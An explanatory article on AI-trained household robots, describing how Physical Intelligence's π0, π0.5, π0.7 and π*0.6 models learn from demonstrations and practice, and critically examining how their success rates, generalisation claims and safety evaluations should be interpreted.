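# General-purpose household and service robots that learn through AI, and how reliable they are

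## How general-purpose robots learn household tasks

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical jobs, such as clearing a table, folding laundry or packing groceries, with one body and one control program. Most robots on sale do a single job. A robot vacuum can only clean floors. A welding arm in a car plant repeats the same seam on every car, and to give it different work an engineer has to write a new program and often fit new tools. Someone can change a general-purpose robot's job by changing its instructions, its training data or the model that controls it, while keeping the same hardware.

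The program that controls the robot is usually a *policy*, which has learned to turn what the robot senses into its next movements. Engineers collect recordings of people doing the job with the robot, and a training procedure adjusts the policy until its output resembles the recordings. Much current research uses a type of policy called a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further to take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the type from its first example in 2023 to models that clean homes that were not in their training data. Some newer systems work differently. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out in October and November 2026, are general AI models that steer robot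 arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code.

### From demonstration to movement

The American company Physical Intelligence tested its first model, π0, on clearing a table, which meant putting dishes, cups and cutlery into one bin and rubbish into another (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024).

A person first shows the robot how to do the task, usually by *teleoperation*, which means controlling the robot from a distance. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a teleoperation rig built for under $20,000. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy every joint angle. Four cameras film the scene while a computer records everything 50 times a second. A complete recording of the task done correctly is called a *demonstration*. The software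 stores the leader arms' positions as the actions to learn, because the followers' positions alone would not capture force. When a follower meets resistance, it lags behind its leader, and the size of that lag determines how hard its motors push.

The policy is then trained on these demonstrations. Each moment of a demonstration pairs what the cameras and joint sensors recorded with what the operator did next. The training procedure gives the policy the sensor data, compares the policy's predicted movement with the operator's actual one, and adjusts the policy's internal numbers to reduce the difference. It repeats this a very large number of times. The whole approach is called *imitation learning*.

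Researchers write such a policy as π(A | o), where o is the observation (camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions) and A is a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk. The policy is a probability distribution because more than one next move can be correct. At a table, one operator reaches for the plate first and another for the cup, and a policy that averaged their movements would send the gripper into the empty space between the plate and the cup.

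Finally, the robot runs the policy. The cameras photograph the table, the policy computes a chunk of movements, the motors carry it out, and the cycle repeats. If someone moves the cup, the next photographs show its new position and the next chunk can direct the arm there. Chunks help because many large models can compute only a few times a second, while an arm needs new commands tens of times a second. A π0 chunk holds 50 movements, and the robot can carry out up to 50 a second, so one chunk covers as little as a second of motion. Kadam and Parsa list π0's computing time as 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

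Black and colleagues trained π0 in two stages. The first used more than 10,000 hours of robot data covering 68 tasks. The second was *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small amount of data for one task, robot or place. It used 5 hours of recordings for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. They wanted both stages because careful demonstrations show how to do a job fluently but contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them has hardly any examples of how to recover from a mistake such as dropping a fork. The broader, messier data from the first stage contains many of these examples.

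The 10,000 hours came from seven *embodiments*, or robot bodies, each with its own arms, grippers, cameras and joints. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the roboticist Wai-keung Fung argues that a skill does not move between bodies as easily as an app moves between phones. A fixed arm can just reach across a table, but a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to stay upright as it reaches. Knowledge of what a shirt looks like, or where its shoulders are likely to be, transfers better than the motion itself. π0 uses the same list of 18 numbers for every robot's joints, grippers and base, which is long enough for the most complicated body. For simpler robots, it fills the unused places with zeros.

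### Trials, success rates and interventions

A *trial* is one attempt at a task from a set starting position, such as with the arms parked and twelve objects on the table. The *success rate* is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task by a stated criterion. The result depends heavily on the criterion. If the robot puts eleven objects in the right place but throws a fork in the rubbish, the trial is a failure under an all-or-nothing rule. Black and colleagues gave partial credit, scoring each trial by the fraction of objects in the correct bin and averaging over ten trials. Under that rule, the same attempt would score 0.92. The two measures can differ widely. If a robot has a 92% chance of placing each object correctly, independently of the rest, it will clear all twelve in only about 37% of trials.

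An *intervention* is any time a person must take over, correct or reset the robot. If someone hands a fork back to a robot clearing a table, the robot has not cleared the table alone, even if it then finishes. Fung would like robots to be judged partly on how long they can work before someone has to step in. For a household, this may well matter more than a success rate.

These numbers describe performance under the test conditions. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is used, such as a lower table, evening light or a kind of cup that appears in no recording. Black and colleagues reported near-perfect scores for π0 on an easy version of table clearing. In the hard version, they laid cutlery on top of rubbish, let objects block one another and added some objects that were missing from the training data. π0 still beat the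 other models by a wide margin, but the researchers did not describe its scores as near-perfect.

Much smaller changes can make a policy fail. Kadam and Parsa describe tests in which researchers altered LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. π0 and OpenVLA, an open model, scored above 90% on the standard version but fell to 0% when the testers moved objects slightly from their training positions. In separate tests, a new camera angle or a new starting pose for the robot cut success from about 95% to under 30%. LIBERO is a simulation with a narrow range of scenes, so these results may overstate how much a broadly trained policy would struggle at a real table. They do suggest that a policy can score very highly largely by memorising where things are.

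### A short history

The first robots to handle laundry ran on hand-written code. In 2010, Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and Pieter Abbeel at the University of California, Berkeley, had a two-armed robot fold towels it had not encountered before, and it succeeded in all 50 trials, according to MoreInspiration's *Robot that can fold towels* (2010). The University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) describes an early method that compared two photographs pixel by pixel to reconstruct the shape of the cloth, and took perhaps five minutes to find one corner. A faster method combined a built-in model of how cloth hangs with two measurements, the lowest point of the hanging item and its outline, and ruled out possible garments and grips until one remained. This method was reliable, but the program handled only cloth, so a task such as clearing a table would have required a new program.

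Imitation learning removed most of that engineering. With ALOHA, Zhao and colleagues (2023) taught a robot fiddly tasks, such as opening a small condiment cup or slotting in a battery, with 80–90% success. Each task took about 50 demonstrations, or roughly ten minutes of recording, but still needed its own policy, which had no general knowledge to draw on. Later that year, Google DeepMind added some general knowledge with RT-2, the model for which researchers coined the term VLA. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models that could answer questions about pictures and trained them to answer with movements. They divided each direction of motion into 256 steps, so the model could output a movement as a short string of whole numbers, like any other text. The robot data came from 13 robots that had worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. Across about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did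 no better than its predecessor on familiar tasks, but roughly twice as well with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. It could pick out a rock as an improvised hammer, which nothing in the robot data covered. However, the web data taught it no new movements, and the largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

In 2024 researchers began to release policies meant for many types of robot. Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained *Octo*, an open model, on 800,000 recordings from a collection pooled by laboratories around the world, and showed on nine robot platforms that others could fine-tune it with little new data. π0 followed in October. It started from a web-trained model, as RT-2 had, and added the fast, smooth motion that two-armed work requires. One set of weights could control all seven of its robot types.

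### Why homes are harder than factories

Manufacturers can set up a factory to suit a robot, with parts arriving in the same position, constant lighting, trained staff on hand and a fence to keep everyone else away. Homes lack these conditions. Kitchen layouts vary from one home to the next, and people leave toys, bags and clothes in different places each day.

Household objects are also difficult for robots. Unlike a sheet of steel, a T-shirt changes shape when a gripper lifts one corner, and it may be inside out or have a sleeve trapped under a towel. Clear glass is hard to detect because in a camera image it looks mostly like whatever is behind it. On a crowded table, the robot has to find each object, work out where to grip it and avoid knocking over its neighbours. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) counts this among the field's unsolved problems.

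A home robot also lacks knowledge that the household has, such as which cupboard the good plates go in, or whether the folded paper beside the bowl is rubbish or somebody's homework. Newman adds that a robot must be able to change its plan when something unexpected happens, such as a child darting into the kitchen. Pets are unpredictable too. A technician restarts a factory robot when it stops, but the only person near a home robot may be an untrained owner, or there may be nobody at all, so each intervention is more of a burden. Fencing the robot off is hardly practical either, because it works in the room the family lives in.

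How hard a task is for a robot has little to do with how impressive it looks. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, but it ran on a predictable track with a fixed finish line. In October 2026, Fung wrote that no robot system could yet reliably do the laundry from basket to ironing. Companies are trying robots in homes anyway, including a San Francisco cleaning venture that Frandino (2026) reported on in the Reuters piece *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* The companies' videos are weak evidence of what the robots can do because, as Newman points out, a clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a room set up to avoid whatever the robot cannot manage.

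### Reliability and safety

Whether a robot finishes a job is a separate question from whether anyone gets hurt when it fails, though people often treat the two as one. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists safety as a challenge distinct from carrying out tasks and coping with new situations.

How reliably a robot completes a task is separate from how safe it is. A light, slow arm with padded grippers that halts at the slightest unexpected contact might leave half the plates on the table but harm nobody. Another robot might clear the table every time but swing a carving knife past a child's face on the way to the bin. The second robot would get full marks under the scoring rule for π0, which counts objects in the correct bin. Hitting a person would not lower its score unless the collision also disturbed the dishes.

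Task success and safety affect each other. A robot that drops a glass fails its task and leaves broken glass on the floor. A robot that stops whenever it touches something will finish fewer jobs, while one that moves faster will finish more but hit things harder. The robot's body matters as well as its policy. Wheeled robots are less likely to fall over than humanoids, as Newman notes, so the same bad decision may stall a wheeled robot but topple a humanoid.

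People will also tolerate far more failed tasks than injuries. A family that eats at the table three times a day needs about 1,100 clearings a year. At a 95% success rate, the robot botches about 55 of them, which is a nuisance if it leaves a fork behind but unacceptable if it injures someone. A few dozen trials can give a rough idea of a success rate, but even a hundred trials without an injury are almost no evidence about an injury that happens once in 10,000 clearings. That rate would mean one injury in about nine years in a single home, or three a day across 10,000 homes.

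## π0.5 and π0.7: one model in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence tested π0 in settings close to its training data. It built its next model, π0.5, to do chores in homes absent from the training data, and published it in April 2025. π0.7 followed a year later. People can also direct it to do tasks that nobody deliberately recorded, and it can transfer a task to a robot that was never recorded doing it. π0.7 keeps the basic design of π0.5, and most of the changes are in the text and images used to instruct the model.

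### The backbone and the action expert

The largest part of a VLA is its *backbone*, the pretrained network that processes images and text. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) takes its backbone from PaliGemma, an open model that combines an image encoder of 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) with a language model of about 2 billion. The encoder divides each camera image into small square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The software also converts each word of the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints into lists of numbers. A transformer, a type of neural network, then updates all these lists over 18 layers. At each layer, a list can draw on the others, so the patches that show a mug can combine with the word "cup". Training on web data helps the backbone learn to link words and images before it trains on robot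 recordings, which cover only a small part of what people keep in their kitchens.

A second, much smaller transformer, the *action expert*, produces the movements. It has 300 million parameters and can use the backbone's lists. Because the backbone cannot use the expert's lists in return, it processes each set of camera images only once, while the expert runs ten times to produce one chunk of movements. Running a network the size of the backbone ten times per chunk would be much slower.

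### Flow matching

The action expert works by *flow matching*, a method that starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step until they form a plausible chunk of movements. In training, the software takes a real chunk A from a demonstration, which for these robots means 50 movements of 18 or 19 numbers each. It draws a chunk of random noise ω of the same size and mixes the two:

Aτ = τA + (1 − τ)ω

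Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is exactly what the operator did. The expert receives the mixture and has to predict ω − A, the direction that leads from the real movement back to the noise. Black and colleagues train the whole model to make this quantity as small as possible, on average over demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ:

H(x, y) + α‖(ω − A) − v(Aτ, o, ℓ)‖²

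- v(Aτ, o, ℓ) is the expert's prediction, given the noisy chunk Aτ, the observation o and the text ℓ.
- ‖…‖² adds up the squared errors over all 900 or so numbers in the chunk.
- H(x, y) is the cross-entropy between the correct text x and the model's predicted probabilities y. It is large when the model gave the correct next word a low probability.
- α sets how heavily errors in movement count against errors in text.

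At run time there is no real chunk to mix in, so the software starts with a chunk of fresh noise. It then computes v and subtracts a tenth of it from the chunk, and repeats these two steps until it has done them ten times. It subtracts because v points towards the noise and the chunk needs to move away from it. For example, one of the 900 numbers might be the target position of an elbow joint on a scale from −1 to 1. If the right value is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, a perfect prediction of v is −0.4 − 0.6 = −1.0. Subtracting a tenth of that moves the number from −0.4 to −0.3, and after ten steps it reaches 0.6.

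Flow matching also keeps the policy from averaging a reach for the plate with a reach for the cup. The first prediction points towards the average because pure noise contains no information about which object the operator reached for. After a few steps, the chunk slightly resembles one reach more than the other, and later predictions move it further in that direction. Depending on the random start, the movement ends at the plate or the cup, and rarely between them.

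Black and colleagues add the expert only late in training. For the first 280,000 steps, α is zero and the model learns movements as short codes, the way it learns words, because this is much faster to train. Writing out codes one at a time is too slow for live control, so for the final 80,000 steps they attach the expert and set α to 10.

### Naming the next subtask

An instruction like "clean the bedroom" leaves open what the arms should do in the next second. π0.5 therefore writes itself a short subtask first, such as "pick up the pillow", and then computes movements for that. With s for the subtask:

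π(A, s | o, ℓ) = π(A | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ)

The model chooses a subtask, π(s | o, ℓ), from the camera images and the overall instruction. The same network chooses movements, π(A | o, s), using only the subtask and what the robot senses. It chooses subtasks less often than movements. People can redirect the robot by giving it a different chore or by naming the subtask themselves.

To find out how much this step matters, Black and colleagues tested other ways of choosing subtasks. The full model scored best, ahead even of a human expert who picked the subtasks live. A version that had subtask labels in its training data but skipped the step when it ran came second, and GPT-4, which had no robot training, came last. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning how chores divide into subtasks, and less from writing out the subtasks when the robot runs. Scores also fell significantly without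 the recordings of people talking a robot through a chore, which made up only about 11% of the subtask examples for the mobile robots.

### Where π0.5's training data came from

The robots in the tests have two arms on a wheeled base with a lift. Robots like these supplied about 400 hours of recordings, from roughly 100 homes, which came to just 2.4% of the examples in the first training stage. The other 97.6% came from

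- lighter arms on fixed mounts, which staff could carry into a wider range of homes;
- many types of robot in laboratories, including recordings that other research groups had published;
- subtask labels that people had added to robot recordings; and
- web images with captions, questions or the locations of objects.

The 2.4% probably understates how much the home recordings shaped the finished model, because in the second stage of training Black and colleagues dropped the laboratory data and trained on recordings of mobile and fixed robots in homes. They kept only successful attempts below a certain length, a choice the company reversed for π0.7.

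They also retrained the model with one source missing at a time. In one test the robot had to put a named object in a drawer, with five objects on the counter and the right one placed furthest away, so that a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. The objects were of kinds missing from the training data: a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, a cigarette lighter and safety goggles. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's announcement, gives the success rates:

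| Training data | Success with unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|
| Everything | 94% |
| Without web data | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in homes | 31% |

The full model managed only 83% with familiar kinds of object, but that test also included putting dishes in a sink, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Five objects are also too few to show much about household goods in general. Still, the drops are large enough to take seriously. On whole chores, such as making a bed, removing the web data made no statistically significant difference, but removing either set of recordings from other robots did.

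### π0.5 in new homes

Black and colleagues tested the robots in three real homes that were absent from the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, an item in a drawer and laundry in a basket, with ten trials of each chore. The training data included these chores, but the rooms and objects were new. Many trials lasted two to five minutes, and the robot received only a general instruction at the start.

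The researchers report that π0.5 succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home, but their scores give credit for partial progress. In the dishes task, the robot earns one point for each of four items it picks up and another for each it places in the sink, so it would score 50% if it picked up all four and dropped them on the floor. The researchers describe fairly mundane failures. The robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it occasionally opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

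The researchers then tested how many homes the training data has to cover. They trained versions of the model on mobile-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and gave each version the same number of distinct examples so that any gain had to come from variety rather than quantity. In mock kitchens and bedrooms, average scores generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model whose training had included recordings from the test rooms.

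The paper's most important result is probably that a new home seems to be roughly as hard for the robot as one it has recordings of, once the training covers about 100 homes. This holds only with the full mixture of data. When Black and colleagues removed the other sources, scores were much lower, even for a model that had trained on the test rooms. Matching the comparison model also does not make either model dependable, since a robot can fail in a familiar kitchen too.

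### What π0.7 adds to the prompt

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model, with a backbone of 4 billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million. It can also take in up to six past frames from each camera, one second apart. The bigger change is in the prompt, which used to be a short description of the task. In the paper's example, the prompt for a robot peeling vegetables names the task and the subtask (picking up the peeler), then sets speed to 8000, quality to 5, mistake to false and control mode to joint.

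The speed label is the length of the recording in control steps, so a lower number means a faster robot. At 50 steps a second, 8,000 steps is two minutes and 40 seconds. People scored the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches in which the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp. The control mode determines whether the model outputs joint angles or gripper positions.

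The prompt can also contain pictures of the *subgoal*, meaning what the cameras should see once the subtask is done. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, but a picture can show it. A separate image-generating model with 14 billion parameters makes these pictures from the current camera views and the subtask, and replaces them when the subtask changes or after four seconds. Each set takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four data-centre processors, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile. Training randomly omits parts of the prompt, so the robot's model also works when some are missing.

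One experiment tested whether the prompt really controls the robot. In the recordings of table clearing, rubbish always goes in the bin and dishes go in a tub. Ai and colleagues told the robot to do the opposite. Earlier models struggled, since a policy that has only ever met one outcome in a scene tends to ignore the words and repeat it. π0.7 did far better. For the equivalent test with a fridge and a microwave, where the robot had to move food in the direction nobody had recorded, the subgoal pictures were critical. (It follows that the robot will throw the crockery away if somebody tells it to.)

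### Learning from poor attempts

π0.7 trained on a good deal of material that π0.5's second stage would have thrown out, including failed demonstrations and the robots' own attempts under earlier models. Some of those attempts came from π*0.6, a version that had improved through practice.

Ordinary imitation learning handles this kind of data badly. If q is the quality of an attempt, the movements in a mixed set of recordings follow

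p(A | o) = Σ p(q | o) × p(A | o, q), summed over all values of q.

Without labels, a policy learns the whole mixture on the left-hand side. If a third of the recordings are clumsy, roughly a third of what it imitates is too. With labels, it learns p(A | o, q) separately for each level of quality, and the operator can request the best one at run time. Ai and colleagues always set quality to 5 and mistake to false. For speed, they choose a length such that only 15% of the recordings of that task are shorter. They can also strengthen the labels' effect by computing the movement with and without them and pushing further in the direction of the difference.

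Clumsy recordings are still useful for training. They show how cloth falls, which doesn't depend on how skillfully it is dropped. Like the messier data in π0's first stage, they also include situations a robot may need to recover from, such as a half-folded shirt with a twisted sleeve.

The evidence comes from folding T-shirts and shorts. Ai and colleagues ranked their human demonstrations by quality and speed and made four training sets: the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. They trained two models on each set, one with labels and one without. The models with labels kept improving as the sets grew, even though the average demonstration got worse. Without labels, adding the weaker demonstrations could make the model worse. The comparison is clean but covers only one kind of task.

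The single π0.7 model roughly matched the success rate of each of the company's existing specialist models for laundry, espresso and box folding. It finished more boxes and difficult laundry items per hour than the specialists did.

### Coaching a robot to use an air fryer

Physical Intelligence's best-known example is a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Ai and colleagues state that their own robot data contained no episode of a robot loading an air fryer. According to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task when it was given just the instruction to load the potato.

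A person then coached π0.7 through the job one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer", and it did much better. The coach took over the subtask step. π0.7 could already pull, grasp and place things, but it could not reliably decide which to do next with an appliance it barely knew.

Each coaching session leaves a record of the camera footage and the instruction the person gave at each moment. After several sessions, the researchers used these records to fine-tune a high-level policy that issues the instructions itself, so the robot could do the task without a person speaking to it. This required no new recordings of arm movements. Ai and colleagues tried it on five tasks, and the autonomous versions scored about as well as live coaching. This may be the paper's most practical idea for households, because most people can explain how to use an air fryer but very few can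 teleoperate a robot.

The robot gets one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the air fryer. Setting the temperature and timer earns no points, so the robot can get a full score without cooking the potato.

Sources disagree about how new the task was. After a long search of the model's training data, Physical Intelligence found two episodes of its own that involved an air fryer. In one, a robot pushed the basket in, and the other is labeled as moving the basket to the left of the counter. There was also some footage in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company argues that these look quite different from what its robot did, so the model must have combined skills from several places. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID clip, an arm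 opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very nearly the sweet potato task with a different object and robot.

Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they cannot be certain which tasks are new. They define generalisation as recombining familiar pieces, and argue that the practical result is the same either way. In an experiment that supports their view, removing the most varied 20% of the robot data substantially reduced performance on short unfamiliar tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker. Removing a random 20% reduced it much less.

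Where a skill came from matters for predicting what else a robot can do, even if an owner only cares that the potato ends up in the air fryer. If success depends on an enormous dataset containing something similar, nobody can tell which appliances a robot will cope with except by trying them. Ai and colleagues put success at over 90% for many familiar tasks, and at 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot.

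### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

Ai and colleagues mounted two UR5e arms at the sides of a table and had π0.7 fold T-shirts with them, although the training data contained no examples of this robot folding anything. The UR5e is an industrial arm, longer and much heavier than the light arms on which the company recorded most of its laundry folding.

On the small robot, operators tilt the gripper and pin the cloth against the table before they lift it. Copying that motion would not have worked well on the UR5e. π0.7 came straight down on the cloth instead, which suits the larger arms better. The subgoal pictures improved the results significantly, probably because they showed what a good grasp would look like on the new arms.

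For comparison, the researchers recruited ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots. All of them knew the small robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each had three trials without a warm-up.

| | Success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 | 80.0% | 85.6% |

Physical Intelligence describes this as matching expert operators, which is fair only in a narrow sense. The operators were experts on a different robot, and the comparison covers only their first three attempts on this one, when they had presumably just begun to get used to it. They also worked by remote control, which is much harder than folding a shirt by hand. Every trial began with a single T-shirt lying flat on the table, so the robot never had to deal with a crumpled heap.

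The numbers are less precise than they look. If about 24 of 30 human trials succeeded, the operators' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 91%. The reported 80.6% also doesn't match any whole number of successes in 30 trials (24 would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%), and Ai and colleagues do not explain why.

The operators and π0.7 failed about equally often, but the progress scores suggest that π0.7 made less progress in the trials it failed. A successful trial earns full marks, so all the missing points must come from failed trials. On that basis, the operators earned about 53% of the points in an average failed trial, and π0.7 earned about 28%.

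The main finding still holds. A robot with no folding data of its own folded shirts four times out of five, which a few years ago would have required a new set of demonstrations. Companies could record skills on cheap, light arms and transfer them to heavy ones, where demonstrations cost far more.

### Long use, rare events and harm

All of these results come from the company itself. Toyota Research Institute's blind trials and the BEHAVIOR challenge's simulated chores provide independent tests of π0.5. The company designed its experiments to measure whether a model generalises, so they leave out much of what a household would want to know.

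The standard comparisons of π0.5 used 40 trials per model. At two to five minutes each, the trials took a little over three hours at most, and a robot in a busy home might well work that long in its first week. That is far too little time for grippers to wear or a camera to slip out of position. Black and colleagues also removed trials that they had cancelled because of robot faults, time limits or other causes. This is sensible when comparing two policies on the same hardware, but an owner would count a chore as not done if the robot broke down.

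For the same reason, the scored tasks mostly leave out rare events. None involves a toddler grabbing the laundry basket or a pan that is already on fire.

The scoring barely accounts for harm. In the π0.7 tests, the robot can lose a point for bumping a doorway, leaving a knife in the wrong place or badly misplacing an item when it lays the table, but there is no penalty for contact with a person. The knife penalty is relevant because π0.7 slices courgettes. π0.5 sends its output directly to simple motor controllers with no collision detection in between, so if its next movement would hit somebody's hand, nothing in the control system that Black and colleagues describe would detect this.

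### Release to outside developers

Physical Intelligence released the weights and code of the earlier model π0 in February 2025. Developers can now also download π0.5 and run it on their own computers, but they need the equipment and expertise to fine-tune it.

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers through a test version of an online service (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). A developer uploads demonstrations, the company fine-tunes a model on its own computers, and the finished model runs in the cloud and sends movements to the robot. The developer then looks at the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this process, a two-armed robot built by Almond, an early user, was smoothing the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. Another partner, Actor, runs a driverless wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah.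 The company gives no success rates for either.

Running the model in the cloud means that a bad network connection can make the robot fail, and some early users had connection problems. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to tolerate delays of up to 240 milliseconds, which covers ordinary lag but not a ten-second router outage while the robot is holding a glass.

It is too early to say whether the service makes robots dependable enough to pay for. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relays a Bloomberg report that investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion two weeks after the launch. Bloomberg's sources said the service had increased investors' interest and that the company had no revenue yet.

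## π*0.6: reliability through practice

According to Physical Intelligence's _π*0.6_ (2025), it is fairly easy to train a robot with demonstrations alone to finish a job half the time, but very hard to train it to finish every time. To address this, the company has the robot practise, using a training method called Recap that learns from the robot's own attempts, including failed ones, and from people's corrections. It announced Recap and the model in November 2025, between π0.5 and π0.7.

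### How small mistakes accumulate

Suppose a robot making espresso grips the portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the ground coffee, at slightly the wrong angle. No operator held it that way, so the recordings don't show what to do next. The policy's next movement is therefore more likely to be wrong too, which puts the robot in an even less familiar position. After a few more steps, the portafilter won't fit into the machine.

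Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. A task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The policy departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of ε per step, measured in the situations the expert gets into. Then

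J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of one run. With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.0001 = 1. The worst case is a task in which all the risk falls on the first step. Because ε is an average over 100 steps, that step alone then has a 1% chance of a mistake, and if the policy never recovers, all 100 steps go wrong. One run in a hundred is a complete failure, which averages out at one bad step per run.

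The remedy is to train the policy on situations that it reaches itself. In Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, the learned policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it got into, and the policy trains again on all the data so far. For a policy with an error rate of ε in its own situations, the limit becomes

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the extra cost is at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the earlier limit. If recovering from a mistake can cost as much as five bad steps, the limit is 0.05. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, and the limit returns to 1. Corrections therefore help most with mistakes that someone can undo, such as a crooked grip, rather than irreversible ones, such as spilled coffee.

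Both formulas give upper bounds and do not predict how often a real robot will fail. Keeping ε small is also harder in the second formula, because the policy has to be right in unusual situations as well as ordinary ones. Moving in chunks reduces T. A 200-second task takes 10,000 movements at 50 a second, but only 200 decisions if the robot carries out each chunk of 50 in full.

### How Recap works

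*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy with a reward, a number that scores how an attempt went. Unlike imitation learning, which needs movements worth copying, it can also use bad attempts. But it is hard to work out which movements caused a failure. For example, the espresso robot can fail to insert the portafilter because it gripped it badly some time earlier.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in _π*0.6_, start with a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tune it on demonstrations of one job. They then go through the following steps, once or several times:

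1. The robot attempts the job hundreds of times. During some attempts, a teleoperator watches and takes over when it makes a mistake. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. The researchers train a second network, the *value function*, to estimate from the camera images how well an attempt is going.
3. They use its estimates to label each movement in the data as positive or negative, depending on whether it improved the robot's prospects by more than a set threshold.
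4. They retrain the policy on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot runs, they set the label to positive.

Corrections alone would leave many problems unfixed. Taking over mid-movement is disruptive, experts vary in how well they do it, and corrections do little to make the robot faster.

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. The value function V therefore estimates roughly how many steps remain, as a negative number, and goes much lower when failure looks likely. The *advantage* of a movement compares what happened with what V predicted:

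advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Say V is −3,000, which at 50 steps a second means a minute of work left. One second later the robot has collected a reward of −50. If V is now −2,950, everything went as expected and the advantage is zero. If V is −2,900, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, so the robot has saved a second. If a crooked grip has sent V down to −3,400, the advantage is −450, although nothing has visibly failed yet. (The real software rescales V to lie between −1 and 0, because some tasks take much longer than others.)

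Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to 10% to favour the quickest movements. They always labelled human corrections as positive, which assumes that the expert was right.

The label works much like the quality scores in π0.7's prompts. Suppose that 70% of the recorded grips are tilted and 30% are straight, and that 20% of the tilted grips and 80% of the straight ones have a positive label. Positive tilted grips make up 14% of all the data and positive straight grips 24%, so a policy instructed to make positive movements will grip the portafilter straight 24 times out of 38, or 63% of the time. The researchers can strengthen the effect with an exponent β:

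p(new) ∝ p(a | o) × [p(a | positive, o) / p(a | o)]ᵝ

In this formula, a is the movement and o is what the robot senses. Setting β to 1 gives the 63% share of straight grips, and setting it to 2 raises that share to 87%. The researchers avoid high values because they can make the movements too aggressive.

If no attempt had ever used a straight grip, no value of β would produce one. New movements have to come from random variation in the policy or from a person's corrections, and Amin and colleagues concede that the method's way of exploring is fairly basic.

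Using the poor attempts seems to help. On T-shirts and shorts, Recap completed far more items per hour than two established methods given the same data. One of them, advantage-weighted regression, gives weak attempts little weight, and its policy was reasonably reliable but slow. The other, PPO, was stable only with very small updates and didn't perform well.

### Espresso, laundry and boxes

The researchers practised and tested on a robot with two arms on a fixed mount and three cameras. Each job had a time limit:

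| Job | Requirement for success | Time limit | Practice attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Take an item from a basket, fold it and stack it | 200 seconds | 600 without corrections, in two rounds |
| Varied laundry | Fold and stack a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with |
| Double espresso | Grind, tamp, brew and serve without a serious mistake, such as a spill | 200 seconds | 414 without corrections, 429 with |
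| Cardboard boxes | Turn a flat sheet into a finished box and stack it | 600 seconds | 1,200 without corrections, 720 with, in two rounds |

In the varied laundry task, the robot learned to fold 11 types of item, including jeans, socks and towels, but the score covers only button-up shirts, which are among the hardest to fold.

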